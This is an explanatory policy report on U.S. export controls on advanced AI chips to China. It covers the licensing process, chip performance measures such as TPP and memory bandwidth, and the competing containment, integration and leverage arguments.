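# Competing U.S. views on what AI chip controls on China are for

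## What do the controls restrict, and who decides?

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China through a licensing system that the Commerce Department runs. The current controls date from October 2022. Since then two administrations have tightened them, partly relaxed them and extended them to some computing services outside China.

American officials, legislators and experts disagree about what the controls should achieve. Supporters of containment, many of whom use other words for it, want to limit China's AI capability and preserve a U.S. lead. Supporters of integration would sell China some American chips because they think this keeps China dependent on American technology and slows its own chip industry. Supporters of leverage would use the controls, or offers to relax them, to win concessions from China. Much of their dispute is about which chips may go to China,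 how many, and who decides.

### AI chips and why models need thousands of them

An AI chip is a processor built to do the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. Most AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first built to draw images by doing many simple sums at once. A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and running it mostly means multiplying and adding them. Training sets the weights by processing huge amounts of data. Inference is using the finished model, for example to answer a question. Both use computing power, or compute.

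Training a large AI model takes many chips. The H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia, can do at best about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a training run of 10^25 operations would occupy one H200 for more than 300 years. Ten thousand of them could finish it in about 12 days at full speed, but would take longer in practice because chips are idle part of the time until data arrives. Inference also takes many chips. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes of memory, and an H200 holds 141. A single copy therefore needs eight chips, and a popular service runs many copies.

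The table compares three Nvidia chips that recur in the debate, with figures from MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a bank's research note.

| Chip | Total processing performance (TPP) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Place in the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 | Made to fit earlier limits |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Sold to China under licence since the rules were eased |
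| B300 (Blackwell generation) | 60,000 | 8.0 | Withheld from China |

Total processing performance (TPP) is the main measure of chip performance in the U.S. rules. It is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 does 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832, the figure the South China Morning Post reports. TPP matters most for training, where the chip does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches.

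Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the chip and its memory. It matters most during inference, when a model writes an answer, because the chip has to read the weights again for each new token (a word or part of a word). Nvidia cut the H20's processing performance to less than a sixth of the H200's but kept most of the bandwidth. Tom's Hardware puts the H20 at 3.3 to 6.7 times slower than the older H100 in AI work, although its memory is faster. The H20 is therefore poor for training but fairly useful for inference.

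Measured output depends on both TPP and memory bandwidth. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 B300 vs H200*, a test with a Chinese model, a B300 produced 3.7 times as many tokens per second as an H200 when each user received 50 tokens a second, which is close to the gap in TPP. At 89 tokens a second per user, the advantage fell to 2.8 times. Fewer users share each reading of the model's weights at the faster speed, so the result probably depends more on bandwidth, where the B300 leads by only 1.7 times.

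Buyers can also make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. Nvidia designed a China version of its Blackwell chip, the B30A, with half the B300's peak performance and bandwidth, and President Trump declined to allow its sale. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* calculated that a B30A training cluster would cost only about 20% more than a B300 cluster that matched it on both measures. By that calculation, limiting the quality of each chip does little unless quantity is limited too.

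Whether a chip is controlled depends on both its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density, which is TPP relative to the chip's area. The H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, was allowed under the 2023 limits, while denser chips are controlled starting at a TPP of 1,600. The Institute for Progress describes the H200 as almost ten times over the threshold, which is correct if the threshold is 1,600.

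### What an export licence permits

*Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the procedural part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export regulations, limits a licence to a particular transaction, with the items, uses and parties that the exporter described in the application. A company with a licence to ship H200s to one Chinese cloud provider may not send them to another. The exporter must tell the other parties what conditions apply. A false statement in the application makes the licence void from the day of issue, and the government can revoke any licence without notice.

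Whether an exporter needs a licence can depend on the customer as well as the destination. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there, even when the chips are going to another country. Renting computing power on chips in another country, known as remote access, raises a separate problem because the chips never enter China.

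### From the statute to a rule

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to a 2020 Congressional Research Service report, the Act restored the president's statutory authority over exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Until shortly before that report, officials had in practice waived licence requirements for many such goods bound for civilian users in China, including in the semiconductor sector.

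Congress gave the controls several purposes, listed in the Act's statement of policy in the U.S. Code. Supporters of containment can point to the aims of restricting goods that add significantly to another country's military potential and of preserving American military superiority. Supporters of integration can point to a passage that ties national security to technological leadership, and leadership to American firms' competitiveness in global markets. Supporters of leverage can point to the aim of furthering U.S. foreign policy. Congress did not rank these purposes and required officials to use the authority only to further all of them, so the Act's text does not settle the present argument.

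The president holds the authority over export controls, and the secretary of commerce exercises it in consultation with the secretaries of state, defense and energy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the controls. Its rules set which chips need a licence and how officials should treat applications. BIS can act quickly because Congress exempted these rules from the usual requirement to publish a draft and take comments first. The January 2026 rule on the H200, for example, took effect on the day it was published. A later administration can reverse a rule just as quickly.

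### From an application to a decision

When a rule requires a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, and other departments can contest the outcome. The regulations set out the following steps.

1. BIS registers the application. Within nine days it approves it, announces an intention to deny it, asks for missing information or refers it to other departments.
2. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy have 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite its legal grounds. BIS treats silence as no objection.
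3. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, in which Commerce sits with the other three. The chair considers their recommendations and decides, normally within 14 days.
4. A department that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a more senior body that decides by majority vote.
5. The next appeal goes to the Export Administration Review Board, under the chairmanship of the secretary of commerce. It also votes by majority.
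6. The head of a department that loses there has five days to take the case to the president.

The whole process should take no more than 90 days, but an application can lawfully stay open much longer because time spent on some steps does not count toward the limit. These include checks on the buyer, requests for assurances from a foreign government and negotiation over conditions. A former chair of the Operating Committee, writing for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, traces the appeal bodies to a 1995 executive order and describes the process as closed-door, which leaves companies unsure which sales to pursue.

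A separate committee controls the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled U.S. goods only under licence. The list restricts sales by customer, so it can cover a sale that the performance limits would not. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, Commerce chairs the committee, whose other members are State, Defense (called the Department of War in recent official documents), Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. A majority can add an organisation, but removal must be unanimous. A member that disagrees with a decision may appeal by the same route, up to the president.

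The formal licensing procedure is a reasonable guide to how officials handle a single application, but a poor guide to who sets the policy. It brings in the president last, to settle disputes that officials could not resolve, whereas the largest decisions on AI chips have come from the top of the administration. Trump announced in December 2025 that H200 sales could go ahead, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the rule afterwards. In November 2026, BIS attributed the text of its own new rule to the Treasury, which has no standing right to review licence applications, and the National Security Council, the president's security staff (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

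### Presumption of denial and case-by-case review

Two chips can both need a licence but have very different chances of approval. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse applications unless there is a special reason to approve them. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits against stated conditions. Approval is possible under the first standard and not guaranteed under the second, but the standard affects who bears the burden of justifying the decision and whether companies apply at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 from the first standard to the second, and officials expected about 100 more applications a year as a result.

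That rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, limits that admit the H200 and exclude the B300. (They would exclude the B30A as well, on its TPP.) To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- American customers will face no delays because of the sale;
- the total processing performance shipped to China in that product will not exceed 50% of what U.S. customers have received;
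- the chips are not for military users, who may not have remote access to them either;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment, by sample if it chooses.

The presumption of denial still applies to applications that include neither the certification nor a commitment to supply it before export. It also applies to sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China and to shipments that start from a third country.

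Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that such conditions have replaced the clear cutoffs of earlier controls and made the policy harder to explain and easier to contest. The numerical limits are still fairly clear. Her point applies better to the certifications, because several of them depend on what a Chinese buyer does after delivery.

### Main decisions, 2022 to 2026

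- 7 October 2022: BIS issues the first broad controls on advanced AI chips for China, which bar the H100.
- 25 October 2023: BIS publishes revised limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and Nvidia makes the H20 to fit them.
- April 2025: The government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the H20 to China, which halts sales.
- July 2025: The administration reverses course and tells Nvidia that it will grant H20 licences.
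- 8 December 2025: Trump announces that H200 sales may proceed for a 25% fee to the government, as JD Supra reports.
- 15 January 2026: The rule that places the H200 under case-by-case review takes effect.
- 16 November 2026: BIS files a rule on remote access through overseas data centres, in force three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

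### Control, diffusion and leverage

Neither the sequence nor U.S. opinion points in one direction. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Sam Winter-Levy (2024) sorted that opinion into three strategies after dozens of interviews with officials, companies and academics. Supporters of control want to keep the most advanced AI technology within a small circle of close allies. Supporters of diffusion want American technology to spread abroad quickly, before competitors establish themselves. Supporters of leverage would bargain country by country, granting access in return for security measures or wider political concessions.

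Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called these "crude, stylized groupings". He drew them mainly with exports to third countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in mind, at a time when Washington was already focused on constraining China. The first two groups often differ over how quickly they expect AI to have major effects. Supporters of control tend to expect dramatic advances in AI within a few years, so they value even a short delay for a rival. Supporters of diffusion more often expect AI to spread through economies over decades, as electricity did, which would make broad adoption more important than getting there first.

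The control view carries over to China more directly than the diffusion view, and becomes containment there. Diffusion corresponds to integration, but selling to China differs from selling to third countries. In the Gulf, American companies compete with Chinese suppliers for customers who could buy from either. Customers in China include companies that train rival models, and the Chinese government is funding a rival chip industry, so a sale there may both keep a market and strengthen a competitor. Someone can therefore support diffusion in third countries without supporting integration with China, and some people favour wide sales elsewhere because they want to keep Chinese suppliers out.

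The United States can use chips as leverage with both the Gulf states and China, but the bargains differ. Washington can ask a Gulf state to distance itself from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, but it cannot ask that of Beijing. In both cases, Winter-Levy's warning applies that a government can undervalue its chips and give them away for minor concessions, or overvalue them and lose the deal and the market.

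The same person can belong to different groups on different questions. Winter-Levy gives the example of someone who supports controls on chips but opposes controls on software. Governments divide in the same way. The Biden administration wrote the 2022 and 2023 rules against China but, in his account, leaned towards leverage with the Emirates. In a Bureau of Industry and Security release, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau under Trump, defended H200 sales by arguing that they would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. That is an argument for integration, but the same administration withheld the Blackwell chips.

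## Why do some want the controls to hold China back?

Until 2022 the United States aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned that aim in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first broad controls on AI chips. He argued in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that this "sliding scale" approach no longer suited the strategic environment, and that because advanced logic and memory chips are so fundamental, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

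A sliding scale keeps the gap between American chips and the chips China may buy roughly the same, because the limit rises as American chips improve, whereas a fixed limit lets the gap grow every year. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* in the same month as the controls. He wrote that officials intended to hold the performance limits constant while the rest of the world advanced. Allen, who supported the policy, also thought they were trying to push Chinese chipmaking below its existing level, and he described their treatment of large parts of China's technology industry as "strangling with an intent to kill".

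Sullivan also drew a lesson from the war in Ukraine in his speech. He said allied controls had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, which showed that export controls could not only prevent a transfer but also impose costs on an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces. He was speaking of Russia, but three weeks later the administration applied much broader controls to China.

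### What officials said the controls were for

The official reasons were narrower than those in the speech. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials said China used advanced chips and supercomputers to produce advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction; to improve the speed and accuracy of its military planning, logistics and autonomous systems; and to commit human rights abuses. Thea Kendler, then an assistant secretary of commerce, added that China was using these capabilities to track and surveil its own citizens.

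These reasons concern particular uses of chips, whereas Sullivan's aim is the largest possible U.S. lead over China. A government that wanted only to prevent certain uses could relax the controls once it could reliably block those uses, but one that wants the largest possible lead has no obvious point at which to stop. Officials did not choose between the two aims. *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the bureau cited Sullivan's phrase about the lead when it briefed the public on the new rules.

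The Biden administration rejected the word "containment". Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, described the policy as "a small yard and high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a small number of technologies. He denied that it was a "technology blockade", said it covered only technology that could tilt the military balance, and pointed out that trade with China had set a record the year before. In Hanoi that September, Biden told reporters "I don't want to contain China" (Fortune, 2023), but he was answering questions about closer ties with Vietnam, so the remark is weak evidence about chips. Boak and Madhani (2023), in *Biden says aim of U.S. outreach to Vietnam is global stability*, quote him making the same denial about the visit.

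Others did use the word "containment". RTHK (2023), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that Xi Jinping, China's president, had accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), by the American law firm Covington & Burling, refers to a "new approach to technology containment", though the firm had no evident quarrel with the policy. The disagreement is largely about scope. The United States was trying to limit Chinese capability in advanced computing, not to contain the Chinese economy as a whole, most of which it continued to trade with.

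### From chips to power

The argument for containment depends on three linked claims. A country's supply of advanced chips limits how much compute it has, compute limits how capable its AI models are, and AI capability affects military, cyber and economic power. Any one of these could be false even if the other two were true, and each needs different evidence.

Chip controls limit China's compute only if China cannot get enough of it in other ways, such as making its own chips, smuggling or remote access. In October 2022 critics objected that a ban on chip sales would hand Nvidia's lost customers to Chinese chip designers. Allen agreed that a ban alone would do this, but he answered that the administration had also restricted chip design software, chipmaking machines and the components of those machines, so Chinese designers would have customers but nowhere to make a competitive product.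 Remote access was a larger gap. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026) notes that Chinese companies including ByteDance and Alibaba train models on advanced American chips in third countries. Judging whether the controls limit China's compute therefore requires an estimate of all the compute Chinese companies can use anywhere, because a count of the chips inside China leaves out what they use abroad.

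The claim that compute limits capability rests on scaling laws, the finding that models improve fairly smoothly as developers spend more on training them. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, helped to document these laws. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, his January 2025 essay, gives a hypothetical example in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods also reduce the cost of reaching any given level, by his guess about fourfold a year. He argues that this does not weaken the case for controls, because developers put the savings into training still better models. American and Chinese developers can both adopt the new methods, and the one with more chips gets further with them.

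Amodei's figures also show the limits of the claim. Suppose a country has a tenth of its rival's compute and access to the same methods. If training costs fall fourfold a year, they will fall tenfold in about 20 months, and the country can then train a model equal to its rival's present one even if it gets no more chips. By then the rival will have a better model. Controls can therefore preserve a gap between two countries for a long time, but they can only delay a particular capability. Testing the claim would require knowing how far Chinese models trail American ones and how much of that gap is due to chips.

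The last claim, about power, is the hardest to check. A better model changes the military balance only if armed forces adopt it and it improves what they do. Sullivan (2026) has since stressed this point in *The Tech High Ground*, which cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's work on how technologies spread through economies and attributes the Soviet Union's failure in the Cold War technology contest to poor adoption. Checking the claim about power would require evidence of AI in use, from military exercises, cyber operations and productivity figures, because AI models' test scores are at best an indirect guide.

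### How many chips one training run needs

The number of chips needed for a training run depends on their quality. Suppose a developer wants to complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, using 16-bit numbers, and each chip averages 40% of its peak speed. With H200s, the developer would need 10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 operations per second × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 seconds), or about 32,500 chips.

The table gives the results, with Nvidia's published speeds and power ratings.

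| Chip | Peak speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | Chips needed | Rated power per chip (watts) | Power for the chips alone (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 217,000 | 400 | 87 |
| H200 | 989 | 33,000 | 700 | 23 |
| B300 | 2,500 | 13,000 | 1,400 | 18 |

Servers, networking and cooling would increase the power needed by perhaps half. The example favours the H20 in one respect, because a cluster of 217,000 chips would probably lose more time to communication and breakdowns than a smaller one. Using 8-bit numbers would halve the number of chips in every row. Using 4-bit numbers would increase the B300's advantage, because it has special hardware for them. That hardware is also why the B300's total processing performance is almost four times the H200's, although its speed in this example is only two and a half times as high.

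A developer limited to H20s would need about 17 times as many chips as one with B300s, and nearly five times the power. With H200s, it would need two and a half times as many chips but only about a quarter more power. Withholding Blackwell chips while selling H200s therefore makes a run of this size more expensive but still possible. This is one reason advocates of containment also object to H200 sales.

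A strict ban would not necessarily prevent any given training run, either. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had about 50,000 Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200. Some were H20s, so its total compute was well below that of 50,000 H200s. Developers also need chips for experiments, failed attempts and serving users, and a country needs enough for several companies. Controls affect this total more than they affect any one model. Amodei is concerned with whether China can get millions of chips.

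### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

Allen argues that China had already decided to replace American chips, contrary to critics who say containment drives it to do so. In CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* (2023), he cites more than $100 billion in semiconductor subsidies that China announced in 2014 and Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial plan with the goal of replacing imported chips in key industries. He says China's strategy was to buy American AI chips for the time being and develop substitutes as soon as possible. He saw "no realistic chance" of persuading China to give up this strategy and concluded that the United States should try to make both parts fail.

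Other advocates have adopted the argument. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, cites the same plan and the five-year plans that followed. Sullivan repeated the point in 2026, writing that relaxing controls on advanced computing would mean "voluntarily surrendering one of the most decisive advantages" that the United States and its allies have.

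China's drive for self-reliance began before the 2022 controls, but the controls may still have changed its pace. Allen himself writes that China "doubled down" after the first Trump administration imposed sanctions on the Chinese technology companies ZTE and Huawei, which suggests that American pressure can strengthen the effort. The Chinese government and Chinese companies may also have wanted different things. Allen's 2022 paper quotes an estimate that Nvidia made 95% of AI chip sales in China, so companies were still buying American chips seven years after the government had called for replacements. Controls could change what those companies buy even if the government's goal stays the same. Judging whether they did requires evidence from after 2022.

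### Three reasons for wanting a lead

People who agree that the controls should limit Chinese AI often want this for different reasons, and the reasons call for different controls.

**Keeping chips from the Chinese military** was the main official reason for the controls in 2022, and it has the most direct evidence. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 21,088 Chinese military procurement contracts from 2020. Allen reports that every AI chip purchase in those contracts specified an American product. He also cites a Wall Street Journal review that found China's main nuclear weapons research institute had repeatedly bought American GPUs.

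The ban covers the whole country because narrower bans had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military institution. The university kept building leading supercomputers with Intel chips obtained through shell companies. China's policy of military-civil fusion is also meant to give its armed forces access to the best commercial technology. Allen concluded that the United States could not keep chips from the military while selling them freely to everyone else in China.

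Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at CSET, made the most detailed recent case for this view in June 2026. He draws on CSET's newer study of thousands of procurement documents, in which the Chinese military asks for drone swarms, target identification systems, cyber tools and software to support commanders' decisions. He thinks the decision software may especially appeal to the military because its officers lack combat experience. American chips can reach these projects directly, through distributors, or indirectly, when a Chinese company trains a model on them and the military adopts it. DeepSeek's models appear repeatedly in the documents. Bresnick also reports that the Trump administration's nominee to lead the National Security Agency told Congress that the Chinese military was "aggressively" seeking American chips.

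Some want the controls to keep the United States ahead through a short, decisive period. Amodei expected in January 2025 that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips to make. If China could get that many, he argued, both countries would have such systems, and China might put more of its talent and industry into military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a time. AI systems could then help build better ones, so a temporary lead might become lasting. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series.

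Amodei told a conference in September 2025 that selling these chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* reports. At Davos in January 2026 he compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Harvey's *Anthropic CEO* (2026). His company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers and so has a commercial interest in the controls. Amodei denies that the controls are a way to avoid competition. He writes that the aim is to prevent Chinese military dominance while letting China share the benefits of AI in medicine and science.

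This reasoning depends on the expectation, common among supporters of controls, that dramatic advances are only a few years away. The comparison with nuclear weapons also assumes a sharp threshold, where a state either has the capability or lacks it. Amodei's scaling laws describe gradual improvement, so such a threshold has to come from something else, chiefly AI speeding up AI research.

**Making time for safety work.** Some advocates fear the AI systems themselves as well as the government that controls them. Developers in a close race have less time to test a model or delay one that behaves badly. If their nearest foreign rival were further behind, they could use part of that lead for safety work. Aschenbrenner made this argument too. Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming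 changes*, he argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, and he proposed chip controls alongside safety research and transparency rules.

Chip controls alone would not be enough for this plan. They may slow Chinese developers, but not competition among American ones, and Amodei expected several American companies to have millions of chips each. Regulation or an agreement among those companies would also be needed to make them use their lead to work on safety. In his 2026 essay, Sullivan proposes using the lead in diplomacy, arguing that greater technological strength would give the United States more influence in negotiating limits on AI risks with China. He cites a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control.

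The three reasons can lead to different judgements of the same event. Amodei writes that he does not think the controls were ever meant to stop China getting a few tens of thousands of chips, because a billion dollars' worth of trade can be hidden but a hundred billion cannot. That much smuggling is tolerable if the aim is to preserve a large lead. It is more serious if the aim is to deny chips to China's military, since even a few thousand could run models for a command system. The reasons also imply different uses of a lead. A government hoping for a lasting advantage would use the time to build more powerful AI as quickly as possible, whereas one worried about safety would use some of it to go more slowly.

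### If military uses need few advanced chips

Many military applications do not need a large training cluster. A drone that recognises vehicles runs a small model on a cheap chip, and developers can train that model on modest hardware. Bresnick concedes that several applications, particularly in computer vision, do not necessarily require advanced chips, and that stricter controls would not endanger China's military AI ambitions "across the board".

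Bresnick replies that other applications do need them, including combining data from many sensors, training and running large language models, and supporting commanders' decisions. This is plausible for training models but less so for running them. Once a Chinese company has trained a model and published its weights, as DeepSeek does, the military needs only enough chips to run it. Controls would then affect the military mainly by delaying or weakening Chinese models in general. Bresnick also notes that many of the procurement requests involve small sums and short deadlines, which suggests that the military is still experimenting and does not yet need much compute for most of these projects.

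The objection therefore weakens the purely military case but does not defeat it. The procurement records are good evidence that the Chinese military wants American chips, but weaker evidence of what it could not do without them. To justify a ban on the whole country, advocates have to rely largely on the claim that frontier models will matter to military power, and therefore on the broader case for a U.S. lead in AI.

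### If the time gained goes to waste

Several advocates also accept that the value of a lead depends on what the United States does with it. Bresnick calls the controls a "delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time", and says the armed forces should use that time to protect themselves against AI-enabled surveillance and to adopt AI of their own. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies says controls need only "delay and degrade" Chinese AI, and wants the United States to use the time to expand allied supply of components, tighten enforcement and deploy American AI faster than China deploys its own.

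Sullivan goes further, now writing that the contest "has no end date" and that the United States will have failed if it pulls ahead by some measure without making its people more secure or better off. He wants the controls to accompany investment in manufacturing, faster military adoption and a wider spread of American technology abroad. His 2022 speech treated the size of the lead as the goal, but under this more demanding standard, the policy could fail even if the controls worked as intended.

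Amodei's theory offers a partial reply. If AI systems speed up AI research, a lead could grow by itself, and the leading country would not need a particularly good plan for the time gained as long as it kept developing AI. But Amodei writes only that there is "at least the possibility" of a durable advantage. The reply also doesn't help those who want time for safety, because they want to slow down the same process that would widen the lead.

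## Why do others want China to keep using American chips?

Supporters of integration think containment has a major drawback that is easy to overlook. Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips have to build or buy alternatives, and they may never switch back.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave the best-known version of this argument on CNBC in July 2025, as Nvidia prepared to resume H20 sales. Axios quotes him as wanting the Chinese to keep using "the American technology stack because they still rely upon it". He said the United States did not sell China its three best chips but was comfortable selling the fourth best. He also wanted to sell enough that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"* (Croucher, 2026) contrasts this remark with the Treasury's preference for cutting China off.

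Lutnick's limit is a ranking, so it rises whenever Nvidia releases a better chip, much like the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned in 2022.

### Who holds this view now

Lutnick was still commerce secretary in November 2026, and he does not seem to have changed his mind. In *Scoop*, Caputo and Curi (2026) cite sources who said he had stalled curbs on Nvidia's sales to China even though Trump had approved action three times. Those accounts come from people inside a bitter dispute, and Lutnick may have had other reasons for the delay.

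David Sacks, Trump's AI and crypto "czar" in 2025, bases his case mainly on competition in other countries. In a post quoted in *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, he warned that China was exporting Huawei chips and DeepSeek models to poorer countries. Unless American technology was just as easy to buy, he wrote, "we will forfeit this technology race in large parts of the world". By March 2026, according to an op-ed in RealClearMarkets, he was chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and still opposing a bill to tighten controls on chip exports.

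Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI as of December 2025, summarized the aim as "Winning the AI race = market share." But he was more cautious about China. Discussing the April 2025 restriction on the H20, he acknowledged "bipartisan and broad concern about what can happen to these GPUs" once they are there. His slogan is therefore weak evidence that he wanted to sell to China.

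Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for sales to China for years and has the most to gain from them. In May 2025 he called the controls "a failure" and said they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from almost 95% to 50%. He resigned on 12 November 2026 in a scandal involving a former executive of a customer accused of diverting chips to China. The customer denies the accusation. Huang was back in the job 11 days later, according to *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* (Tatlow, 2026).

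Huang continued to argue for chip sales to China after the scandal. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he told Congress in December that a complete ban would push China to expand its own industry. He accepted that national security requires some limits on sales, but wrote that within those limits "America is stronger when U.S. companies compete — and win". *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican said Huang had "recanted", but this concerned chip smuggling, not his support for sales.

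The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank close to the technology industry, would have chip controls distinguish between civilian and military customers. Its spring 2025 paper *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* supports keeping advanced AI out of China's armed forces but calls the loss of the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". ITIF would rather restrict the machines that make chips, because it is "easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". It welcomed the return of H20 sales that July.

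### Two policies called the American AI stack

The "American AI stack" is a package of U.S. chips, software, cloud services and models. Officials use the phrase for both the policy of promoting the package in third countries and the policy of selling some of its chips to China.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released about a week after Lutnick's interview, is mostly about third countries. It proposes exporting the full AI stack, including models, applications and standards, so that other countries do not adopt a rival's. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) quotes the plan's offer to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", a group unlikely to include China.

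The plan aims to "prevent our adversaries from using our innovations to their own ends". It treats denying them advanced computing power as a matter of national security and recommends stronger enforcement of the chip controls, including checks on where exported chips are. Phenomenal World sees a contradiction between this aim and Lutnick's hope of getting Chinese developers addicted. The contradiction is real, but it concerns sales to China and does not affect the rest of the export plan.

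The executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, issued with the plan, created the AI export programme. Under the programme, groups of companies can propose packages of chips, models and applications for foreign customers, and may receive federal help such as loans. The proposals must still comply with export controls, so the programme does not itself open the Chinese market.

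Someone can therefore support the export programme and oppose chip sales to China, where the customers include companies that train rival models. Sullivan, for example, wants tight controls on China and a wider spread of American technology elsewhere. Selling H200s to China could even hinder the programme if Chinese companies used them to build models that compete with American ones in third countries.

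Until quite recently, technology companies treated controlling chip exports to China and spreading American technology abroad as separate policies. When the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major company suggested giving China leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World. In September 2025 Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, said that the most advanced chips "should be export controlled", then argued for spreading American technology around the world.

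### The cost of leaving CUDA

AI developers depend on Nvidia largely because of its software. CUDA (Compute Unified Device Architecture) is a set of programming tools that Nvidia released in 2007 for its own chips. Most AI developers use it indirectly, by writing their programs in a free framework such as PyTorch, which passes the heavy arithmetic to Nvidia's software libraries. Moving a model to Huawei's Ascend chips takes several steps.

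1. Engineers install Huawei's own programming tools and an adapter that connects them to PyTorch.
2. They rewrite any routines that they had written specially for Nvidia chips. Leading developers have many of these, because a small gain in speed saves a lot of money on a large run.
3. They retune the program, since a way of dividing up work that suits one chip can be slow on another.
4. They check the results. Small differences in rounding can build up during training and spoil a model.
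5. For a large training run, they get thousands of chips to work together and to recover when some fail.

Immature software probably causes the most trouble in the last step. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese chips are less reliable than Nvidia's, mainly because of their software, and that this makes training significantly slower and more expensive. Inference is easier to move because the developer only has to adapt a finished model, and a failed chip interrupts some answers but doesn't endanger months of training.

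This is a problem for Lutnick's formula because the chips that create the most dependence are also the ones that supporters of containment most want to withhold. The H20 is useful mainly for inference, so it probably ties Chinese developers to Nvidia less than a good training chip would. The H200 would tie them more closely because they can train large models on it, but for the same reason it adds more to China's AI capability.

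Switching costs also delay a move to Chinese chips more than they prevent it. ITIF cites analysts who expected Huawei's newer chips to match Nvidia's H100 at 60–70% of the cost. Suppose a Chinese company spends $1 billion a year on Nvidia chips and could get the same computing power from Huawei for $700 million. If moving its software cost $600 million, the savings would cover that in two years. Government subsidies or tools already shared by other Chinese companies would shorten that time.

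The example depends heavily on whether Huawei's chips match those analysts' expectations. Based on Huawei's published plans, AI Frontiers says Huawei will have no chip that competes with the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. The H100 and H200 have the same processing speed and differ mainly in memory, so the two forecasts are hard to reconcile. If the later date is right, a company that can still buy H200s has little commercial reason to switch.

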